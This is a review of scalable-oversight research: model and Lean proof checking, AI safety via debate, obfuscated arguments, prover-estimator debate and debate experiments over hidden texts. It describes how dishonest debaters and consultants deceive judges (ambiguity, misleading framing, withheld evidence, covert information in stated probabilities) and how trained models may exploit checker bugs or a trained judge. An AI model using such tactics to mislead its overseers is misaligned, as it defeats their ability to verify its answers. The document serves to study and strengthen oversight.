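*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) applies the same ideas to more advanced mathematics. Its verifier also trained with a meta-verifier, and it accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all accept it. The verifier scored 82.1 on a version of F1, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. If each check independently has a 30% chance of detecting a certain flaw, the chance that at least one of the eight detects it is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. But if each check also has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid proof, the eight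 together reject 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, of valid proofs. Repeated checks by one model are also unlikely to be independent. They don't help with a kind of flaw that the model never detects, and the omissions that Park and colleagues describe suggest that such flaws exist.

Another approach is to have the model check a proof one step at a time. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that a model working this way approved fewer invalid proofs than one that judged each proof as a whole. The test had only 21 proofs, ten of them invalid.

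### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a program can replace the model judge. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The user writes the theorem and proof in a precise language, and software called a proof assistant checks that every step follows. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. A confident tone or a familiar-looking argument does not affect the check, and a missing step makes it fail unless the software can fill the gap itself.

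Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for routine use. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In 2026, AI made it practical to translate ordinary proofs into formal ones. Hales reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September, came to 13 million lines of Lean, which AI generated in 11 days.

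In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains, but none of the three did. If someone had formalised the faulty argument, Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. The withdrawals are weak evidence about how reliable the other papers are, because all three stem from one error and more than half of the papers had no code.

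A successful check settles that the proof establishes the formal statement. A reader still has to confirm that this statement is the one the paper makes in words. Xena, a blog about Lean for mathematicians, illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and for *n* of 3 or more it rules out any solution to

*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*.

A natural way to write this in Lean makes it false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. It is more dangerous to make the statement trivially true by mistake. If the author had also required *a* to be less than 0, no natural number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

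The formal statement may also cover less than the paper does. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but someone who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

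Slides from Lean (2026) describe how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original, provided the data fit within a size limit. The proof covers every input within that limit, which no set of tests could do. But the theorem does not require the compressed data to be smaller, so a program that left all data unchanged could satisfy a theorem of the same form.

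The checker can also contain bugs. Xena mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind that could make it accept a false proof, and a model trained against the checker might learn to exploit such a bug. The part of Lean that has to be trusted is small, and programmers have written several independent versions of it, so readers can check the same proof with more than one.

Reading a formal theorem's statement can take far more work than running the proof checker. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a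 mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

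## Debate between people: cross-examination and the problem of obfuscated arguments

Proof assistants can check few arguments outside mathematics, so someone still has to decide whether a critic's complaint is right. Another model could review the complaint, as Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier did, but its review could be wrong too. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed letting two models criticise each other until they disagree about something simple enough for a person to check.

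### The debate game

Two models receive a question and each states an answer, though the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one model can gain only what the other loses. After training, a developer can take a model's first answer and skip the debate.

Suppose a judge asks two models, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped early might have chosen Bali without thinking of the passport, or rejected it without knowing about the faster service, so the debate continues until one side can no longer change the judge's mind. Nobody has to compare the beaches or the weather,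 because the debate follows only one of the many lines of argument the models could have taken. If both models argue as well as they can, the result should show who would win the whole argument. In the same way, an amateur can watch one game of Go between two professionals and guess which is stronger.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test in each setting, but they support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human judge with a fast computer program. On its own, the program can answer only questions it can solve quickly. Given a model's solution, it can also answer questions whose solutions it can check quickly. If two models with unlimited computing power debate in front of it for many turns, it can judge any problem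 in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows where this power comes from. Alice says how many primes there are among the first million or so numbers, and how many are in each half of the range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has then checked 20 additions and one number instead of a million numbers. But Bob has to know which half is wrong every time, and the theorem guarantees this only by assuming he has unlimited computing power.

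Language models could not yet hold a useful debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels, which two debaters took turns revealing. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. When the dishonest debater had to name its digit in advance, the honest debater won only if it could beat all nine possible false claims.

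| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, liar can switch digits | Honest side wins, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the improvement came from preventing the dishonest debater from changing its answer. The experiment also favored the honest debater because both sides could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them. The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest one could not show that part of an 8 was missing.

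### How dishonest debaters escaped

In 2019, an OpenAI team that included Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano and Irving began testing debate with people in all the roles. The debaters understood a tricky physics problem that the judge did not, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other used any means to defend a worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In the early debates, which had few rules, even smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable.

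The team looked for tactics that beat the current rules, then changed the rules. This method shows what a determined liar can do, but not how often ordinary debaters would succeed.

Vagueness was one effective tactic for dishonest debaters. To avoid a question, they would pretend not to understand it, or call it ambiguous and ask a new one. The judge soon lost track of which objections had been answered. The team therefore made debaters split their arguments into explicit claims, to which the opponent could attach objections. Each new round dealt with a single claim and the objection to it, and the judge ruled only on the last round.

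Dishonest debaters also gained an advantage by framing the problem first. They would break it down in the wrong way and support that breakdown with statements that were each true, so an honest debater who attacked the statements one at a time found nothing false. The team responded by having both sides present their arguments simultaneously, so that neither could frame the problem first. Later they added to every round the question of which answer was better, given everything both sides had said. A debater could choose to pursue that question and so attack the framing itself.

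Some of the problems came from scoring debates by counting wins. If the honest estimate of a claim's probability is 98%, a debater who says 99.99% will look better 98% of the time. The team switched to a scoring rule that penalises overconfidence heavily enough to make the honest estimate the best one to give.

### Asking a copy what it meant

Breaking arguments into small claims made another tactic easier. For example, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges either supporting claim, the debater can defend it by listing 2, 3 and 5 for the first or 5 and 7 for the second. The total is wrong because it counts 5 twice.

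Both lists are right if "between" includes the end points, but then the argument counts 5 twice. If the second range starts just after 5, nothing is counted twice, but the range contains only one prime. No single meaning of "between" makes the whole argument work. The debater hides this by choosing the meaning after seeing which part the opponent challenges, so a judge who rules on only that part sees a reasonable claim.

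The team's remedy was a form of cross-examination. When a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater. Later the opponent can ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, so it can't adjust its answer to suit. In the example, the opponent asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5:

- If the copy says no, the opponent attacks the claim that there are two primes in that range.
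- If it says yes, the opponent attacks the step that adds the two counts together.
- If it gives different answers when asked repeatedly, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.
- If it refuses to answer, the opponent quotes the refusal.

A dishonest debater's best remaining option is to decide every detail of the argument at the start and stick to it. The flaw then stays in one place, where the opponent can attack it.

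The opponent could have asked in advance for a definition of a word like "between". Ambiguity was harder to resolve in the physics debates. In one, a debater argued about "the displacement due to the iceberg", counting the air trapped in the ice when defending one step and leaving it out when defending another. The phrase had several other reasonable meanings, and spelling them all out would have taken more text than the judge could read. The judge doesn't see the cross-examination, only the answers that a debater chooses to quote.

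In the complexity analogy, questioning copies of a debater extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP. This class includes problems whose solutions are too long to write down but can be checked easily in small parts. Copies that answer consistently take the place of the written solution, and the opponent can ask them for any line of it.

People can't be copied exactly as programs can, so the researchers tried having human debaters go back whenever a cross-examination answer came as a surprise, settle the meaning and replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, since a losing player could keep sending the debate back. The researchers also proposed teams of two, in which a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate would answer the question. If the opposing team could tell the teammate's answer from the debater's own, it would win. The researchers had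 not tested this version when they described it, and a side that expects to lose could call for the test and win half the time by guessing.

Copies may also cause problems in training. The rules reward a model for surprising its opponent while agreeing with its own copies, even though the opponent and the copies are all the same model. The team suspected that such a game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never converge.

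### A flaw that neither side can find

Cross-examination settles what an argument means, but it doesn't help if nobody can find the mistake in it. In one debate, Barnes played both sides. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle to argue that water squirts farther from one pipe than from another. As the honest one, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say where the argument failed. The team later found that they could write such arguments, which they called obfuscated arguments, for every physics question they were studying.

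Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is wrong, but neither debater knows which. Each step is 99% likely to be right. If the judge has time to examine one step, the honest debater can only choose at random and has a 1% chance of exposing the error. If the judge can examine 20 steps, the chance is still only 20%. A judge who initially thought the argument equally likely to be valid or flawed, and found nothing wrong in 20 steps, should still think it 44% likely to be flawed (0.8 / 1.8).

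The honest debater can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a valid argument of 100 steps. A judge who distrusted all long arguments would reject the valid one too, and many true conclusions have no short proof. The judge would still have some reason for distrust, because if each step independently had a 99% chance of being right, all 100 would be right only 37% of the time.

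Obfuscated arguments are easy to construct. To defend a false claim *F*, a debater picks a statement *A* that both sides consider about 50% likely, then makes two claims: *A* is true, and if *A* is true then *F* is true. If *A* is true, the second claim is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false and the second counts as true in formal logic. So exactly one claim is false, but nobody knows which. The debater can split each claim again with a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false.

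*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can divide the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that each one contains no factor. Both sides know that at least one of these claims is false, but finding a false one would mean factoring the number, and RSA encryption is secure only if that is too hard.

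Here the honest debater might persuade the judge that failing to find a factor proves very little. Barnes and Christiano saw no equivalent reply in physics, because an expert's distrust of an argument often rests on experience that is hard to put into words. But they had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether someone else could find the flaws. Their examples show that knowledgeable people can fool themselves in this way, but not how often a trained model would discover the tactic.

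*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) names obfuscated arguments as the main way a debate could fail to reach the answer that examining the full argument would give. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists them among the open problems of debate. The OpenAI researchers had concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn it.

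### Making the debater write everything out

An honest debater doesn't need to search for a hidden flaw if the whole argument is written out. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) require one debater to write out every step in a form that a person could check. The other debater may dispute any step, and the judge rules on that step alone. In a debate about a long legal contract, a human rater would see only a few sentences.

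The method is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. Both limits hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

A number that doesn't grow can still be very large. People don't always give the same verdict on the same step, so one version of the protocol works with probabilities. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set it out in detail. The first debater states how likely a yes is at each step. Both debaters contribute to a random number that then decides the outcome, so neither can control it. If the opponent disputes a stated probability, the verifier collects

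192 *d*² log 100

independent samples of that step and compares their average with the debater's figure. Here *d* is 150*K*, rounded up, and *K* measures how far small errors in the steps can shift the final result. With *K* = 1 and the natural logarithm, this comes to about 20 million human judgements of one step. The figure comes from a proof and may be far higher than necessary, but it shows how far the guarantee is from a usable procedure.

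A more basic limitation is that the debater has to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model's reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long to produce. To supervise such a model, a developer has to go back to exploring only part of the argument, which makes obfuscation possible again.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little of a debate the judge needs to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right answer. Suppose the disputed answer comes from a circuit of about a million simple logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate,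 one for its claimed output and two for its inputs. In general, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a circuit with *s* gates.

They also call this procedure cross-examination, although nobody questions a copy. They prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only about log *n* bits, where *n* is the length of the question. In theory, then, the judge's reading time is not the main obstacle. But the result assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't cover flaws that the honest side cannot find.

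### Estimating instead of locating

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the honest side no longer has to locate the flaw. The prover, Alice, divides a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. In the next round she divides that subclaim, and in the last round a human judges whether Bob was right.

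Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true, and exactly one is false, but neither side knows which. Bob can honestly give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If a human judges that subclaim next, her reward is the difference between Bob's estimate and the truth, and it is negative if she has the direction wrong. If she picks at random and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero. Her expected reward is positive only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

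In longer debates, Alice can also earn rewards by catching Bob in an inconsistency. If he gave a subclaim a 90% chance, Alice said that was too high, and his later estimates for its parts imply 50%, she gains 0.4. Later rounds carry more weight so that an honest prover who eventually catches a dishonest estimator recovers earlier losses.

However, Bob can give the same estimates for a valid argument. If all ten subclaims are true, Alice earns only 0.1 for saying "too low", even though Bob was completely wrong about the original claim. She therefore needs an argument in which small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. A division into subclaims is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of changing from its true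 value. A smaller *ρ* means a more robust argument.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 papers must support the claim, and 66 do | 17 | about 4 |
| A majority of 99 papers must support the claim, and 50 do | 1 | 50 |
| All 100 steps must be right | 1 | 100 |

An honest prover can win only by finding a sufficiently stable argument. Without one, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true and both debaters know it. A dishonest prover still loses on average, so instability leads the protocol to reject right answers rather than accept wrong ones. The protocol suits evidence from many separate studies much better than it suits mathematical proofs, which a single bad step invalidates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

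The original version of this guarantee, the paper's main theorem, contained an error because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. Three of the authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 version corrects it by using the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

Bob's task may also be harder than the theorem suggests. The bound on his computation contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof constructs his estimates by repeatedly correcting them wherever Alice could distinguish them from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure without already having the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training would still have to find one.

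*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimates with a simpler rule. Bob first checks how sensitive Alice's argument is. If a few errors could overturn it, as when 50 of 99 papers support her, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers support a claim that is false, at least a quarter of those papers must not support it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing one of them, even if he doesn't know which they are.

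If the argument has *d* levels of subclaims, Bob exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64 per debate. Alice never loses if she is honest and has a stable argument, so one loss is enough to expose a lie, and 191 debates would catch one with 95% probability. Checking every subclaim could mean examining 99³, or about 970,000, of them. The guarantee applies to each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does.

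Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only to obtain verdicts, because any such protocol needs a number of judgements proportional to *ρ*ᵈ. When every step has to be right, *ρ* is as large as the number of subclaims, and the judge has to check about as much as in an exhaustive search. The original problem therefore remains for the flawed argument with 100 steps. Bob is as capable as Alice, and a better protocol might exploit this, but nobody has yet shown how.

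### Whether debaters would learn to be honest

These theorems describe what good strategies would achieve, but a model still has to learn one. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who don't know in advance how the judge decides, and who see one verdict per question but never the correct answer. The researchers construct cases in which opposing debaters can never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate to test the judge learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

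Errors by the judge can also multiply. For any fixed number *d* above 1, Lechner and colleagues describe a problem that the best learner learns to solve after *d* mistakes if every verdict is right. If *k* verdicts are wrong, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the error rate can eventually fall to about the rate of wrong labels. These are worst cases, and real questions may lead to far fewer mistakes, but they make it risky to assume that a model will usually be right because its judge usually is.

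Even a debater that wins honestly can influence the judge in other ways. In the protocol with probabilities, a debater may report a figure slightly above or below the true one without losing a challenge. Holland and colleagues show that it can use this freedom to convey a little information about an unrelated question in each round, and that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for small deviations that persist over many rounds, though this gives the verifier more work. Their result concerns what a transcript reveals, and they did not test whether this information would change people's beliefs.

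There is little evidence about how the newer protocols work with real models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a main theorem of doubly-efficient debate in Lean, which confirms the proof but doesn't test its assumptions about debaters and judges. Most experiments with model debaters use simpler formats, such as arguing over a text that the judge can't read. Researchers have trained language models in prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning on long multiple-choice problems with known answers, but the training failed. They argue that insufficient scale is not the only reason, because the way language models learn from gradual updates violates assumptions behind the theoretical guarantees.

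## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

To test debate, researchers need questions that the debaters can answer but the judge can't, and they need to know the correct answers themselves. Most early experiments created this gap by hiding a text from the judge. The debaters read a short story, and the judge answered a question about it based on what the debaters wrote.

### How the design works

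The stories and questions usually come from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters, with questions that most people got wrong when they had 45 seconds to search the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. The judge chooses between the right answer and the wrong one that earlier readers found most tempting, and one debater argues for each.

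Debaters can quote the story, and software marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text. As with the pixels in the 2018 digit experiment, debaters choose which evidence to show but can't fake it. Without this check, a dishonest debater could make up a different plot and the judge couldn't tell.

The judge is like someone supervising an expert who has read far more than they have. General knowledge rarely helps, because the plots are fictional. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge started out between 45% and 55% confident in each answer.

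However, the debaters' only built-in advantage over the judge is that they can read the text. Once a debater quotes the decisive sentence, the judge can usually see what follows from it. A future model may also reason better than its supervisor, who might then have all the evidence and still not understand it.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues chose a hidden text for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) partly because debate had failed without one. On general-knowledge and similar questions, GPT-4 debaters did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, and rarely helped a GPT-4 judge. Debaters assigned a wrong answer also tended to concede. The successes with hidden texts therefore come from a setting that researchers selected partly because debate works there.

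### Written arguments that did not help

The first tests with QuALITY found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. Then 194 online workers, who could see the story for only 90 seconds, chose between the answers. The workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate when they also had the excerpts but no arguments.

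These arguments did not respond to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. This time 16 judges, selected for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. After both rounds, judges who saw the arguments chose the right answer 72.2% of the time and the wrong one 20.7% of the time. Judges who saw only the story and excerpts did slightly better, at 74.8% and 17.5%, but the differences were not statistically significant.

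Both groups in the second study had the excerpts, so the study measured what arguments add to evidence the judge already has. Later experiments mostly tested whether two opposing experts are more useful than one. A positive result in those experiments is compatible with these null results.

### How consultants hid the evidence

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, most of whom had debated competitively. The judge could not see the story, but could ask questions after each round and decide when to stop. In consultancy, a single expert defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, with twice as much space per turn as a debater. The researchers designed consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is.

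They scored judges by log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and ended with 80% on the right answer would score −0.42, while one who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1.

| Experts | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% |
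| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

With human experts, debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. The average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy, so consultancy judges would have scored better on average by saying 50% at the start.

Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. They could do this without false quotations, by showing sentences that seemed to support the wrong answer and leaving out those that refuted it. Careful questioning sometimes brought out the missing evidence, but in 52% of the mistaken verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get it. Khan and colleagues saw the same problem in their consultancies. If no contrary evidence appears, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate,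 the opponent has read the story too and can quote the missing sentence.

GPT-4 was much less skilled at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer as a consultant, but only 74% of the time when it defended a right one. It also quoted less and often repeated itself. Michael and colleagues infer that more skilled experts make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. This is plausible, but people and GPT-4 differ in more than skill. Human debate's advantage over consultancy was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers introduced consultancy months after they began collecting debates.

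### Measuring and increasing persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of skill more directly by making model debaters progressively more persuasive. They measured persuasiveness by how often a judge picked a debater's answer, whether or not it was right. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides the second time.

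The researchers then ran a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of optimisation. They summarised the results as Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. A debater rated *E*₁ should beat one rated *E*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Their strongest GPT-4-Turbo debater had a rating of 141 and a GPT-3.5 debater had −60, so GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of their debates.

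Best-of-N raised debaters' ratings more than having a model criticise drafts for the debater to revise. With *N* = 16, the debater writes 16 versions of its argument. Another model, which can't see the story, reads each one beside a placeholder in which the opponent merely asserts that its own answer is best. The version that makes this model most confident in the debater's answer goes into the debate. Debaters on both sides do this, and no step uses the correct answer.

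When copies of the same debater argued against each other, judges were more accurate if the debater had a higher rating. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. The researchers then tested the best debaters with 21 human judges, who made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

| What the judge received | Model judge | Human judges |
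|---|---|---|
| The question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story got 92.5% right, so debate closed more than half of the gap for model judges. Letting human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to their accuracy.

The link between persuasiveness and accuracy is less certain for strong debaters than the overall trend suggests. The choice of language model affected ratings more than the amount of optimisation did, so much of the trend reflects differences between weak and strong models. Ratings from model judges also predicted human judges' accuracy only roughly. For example, two weaker debaters, rated 79 and −60, led human judges to similar accuracy.

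Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, found a similar trend by evolving the instructions they gave to debaters. In each generation, they kept the half that won most often and had a model write variations. In one setting with a small model, ratings correlated strongly with judge accuracy (0.892). However, this comparison covered only ten questions and apparently included strategies the researchers had deliberately kept bad, which would strengthen the correlation. In another run, deceptive strategies overtook rational ones in the last two generations, so winning strategies are not necessarily honest.

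### Why persuasion can help in debate and harm in consultancy

In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Consultants defend each kind half the time, so accuracy is (85 + 50) / 2 = 67.5%. If optimisation raises those rates to 95% and 75%, accuracy falls to (95 + 25) / 2 = 60%. Acceptance rises for both kinds of answer, but more for wrong ones, where consultants had more room to improve. Khan and colleagues saw this pattern, and suggest that ordinary training had already made models good at defending right answers.

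A debate judge has to choose one answer, so the effect of a technique that makes both sides equally more convincing largely cancels out. Accuracy rises if optimising the debaters for persuasiveness helps the correct side more, for instance because a wider search finds the sentence that settles the question. In consultancy, by contrast, the judge hears only one side, and persuasion can lower the judge's threshold for accepting an answer (the decision criterion in signal detection theory) until almost any answer passes.

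Accuracy may have fallen in consultancy partly because the judge tended to agree with the consultant, accepting the strongest consultants' answers more than 90% of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael avoided this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) by training GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to remove that tendency. With this judge, consultants' persuasiveness had no clear effect on accuracy.

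### Training debaters to win

Best-of-N does not train the debater, and an early attempt to do so was inconclusive. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes versions of Claude 2 trained by reinforcement learning to write opening statements. The debaters became more convincing, but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% as the judge itself trained on the correct answers. A judge that saw no arguments scored 67.2%, so debate had less room to help than in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

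Arnesen and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. The model then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from each one to its end. The reward for a speech was the judge's final confidence in the answer it defended. Training made the model more likely to write the higher-reward speech, and the effect was stronger when the two rewards differed more. Again, the debater was never told which answer was correct.

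This second stage of training raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points on 433 questions. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Consultants trained in a similar way seemed to quote less, and they repeated themselves more. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which was not used in the training (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit the trained judge. Later experiments train debaters by reinforcement learning on a larger scale.

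Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with stronger forms of consultancy, averaging the results over several stages of training.

| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together | 75% |
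| Debate | Speeches for both answers, by debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

Debate was 9 points more accurate than single consultancy, but 7 of those points remained when neither side saw the other's argument. One-turn debates, which leave no chance to reply, were also as accurate as two-turn debates. The other 2 points may not come from replies either, because the consultants had trained without an opponent and may have learned worse habits.

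### Whether the quotations do the work

If replies matter so little, debate may help mainly by showing the judge the relevant parts of the story. Khan and colleagues tested this by removing either the quotations or the arguments. Model judges did worse with arguments alone, because dishonest experts could lie more easily. They did best with quotations alone, so adding the arguments reduced accuracy. Parrish and colleagues' excerpts had also helped people. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage comes from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

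The amount of quotation can't explain the whole advantage of debate over consultancy. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters only 3.5%, yet judges were more accurate in debates. Who selects the quotations also matters, because an opponent has a strong reason to look for the sentence that refutes a dishonest answer, which a dishonest consultant has no reason to show. Opponents often failed to find it, though. In Khan and colleagues' study, the debater with the right answer chose quotations poorly in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong.

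These experiments are therefore good evidence that an opponent makes it harder to hide information. They are much weaker evidence that an opponent can expose a bad inference from information everyone can see, as in the puzzle about the secretary's letters. The later experiments in which nothing is hidden test that more directly.

### Letting the consultant choose its answer

Debate may also look better than it is when compared with consultancy, because consultants are forced to defend wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues therefore use open consultancy as their baseline. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed this method, which also trains the model to choose which answer to defend. If right answers are easier to defend, a model trained to win approval should choose them.

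Open consultancy could beat debate if the judge is erratic. Suppose the arguments for the right answer are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reactions vary so much that the right answer wins only 52% of debates. A consultant that knows which answer is more convincing on average will choose the right one every time. Roger estimated a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY if researchers trained the consultant by reinforcement learning.

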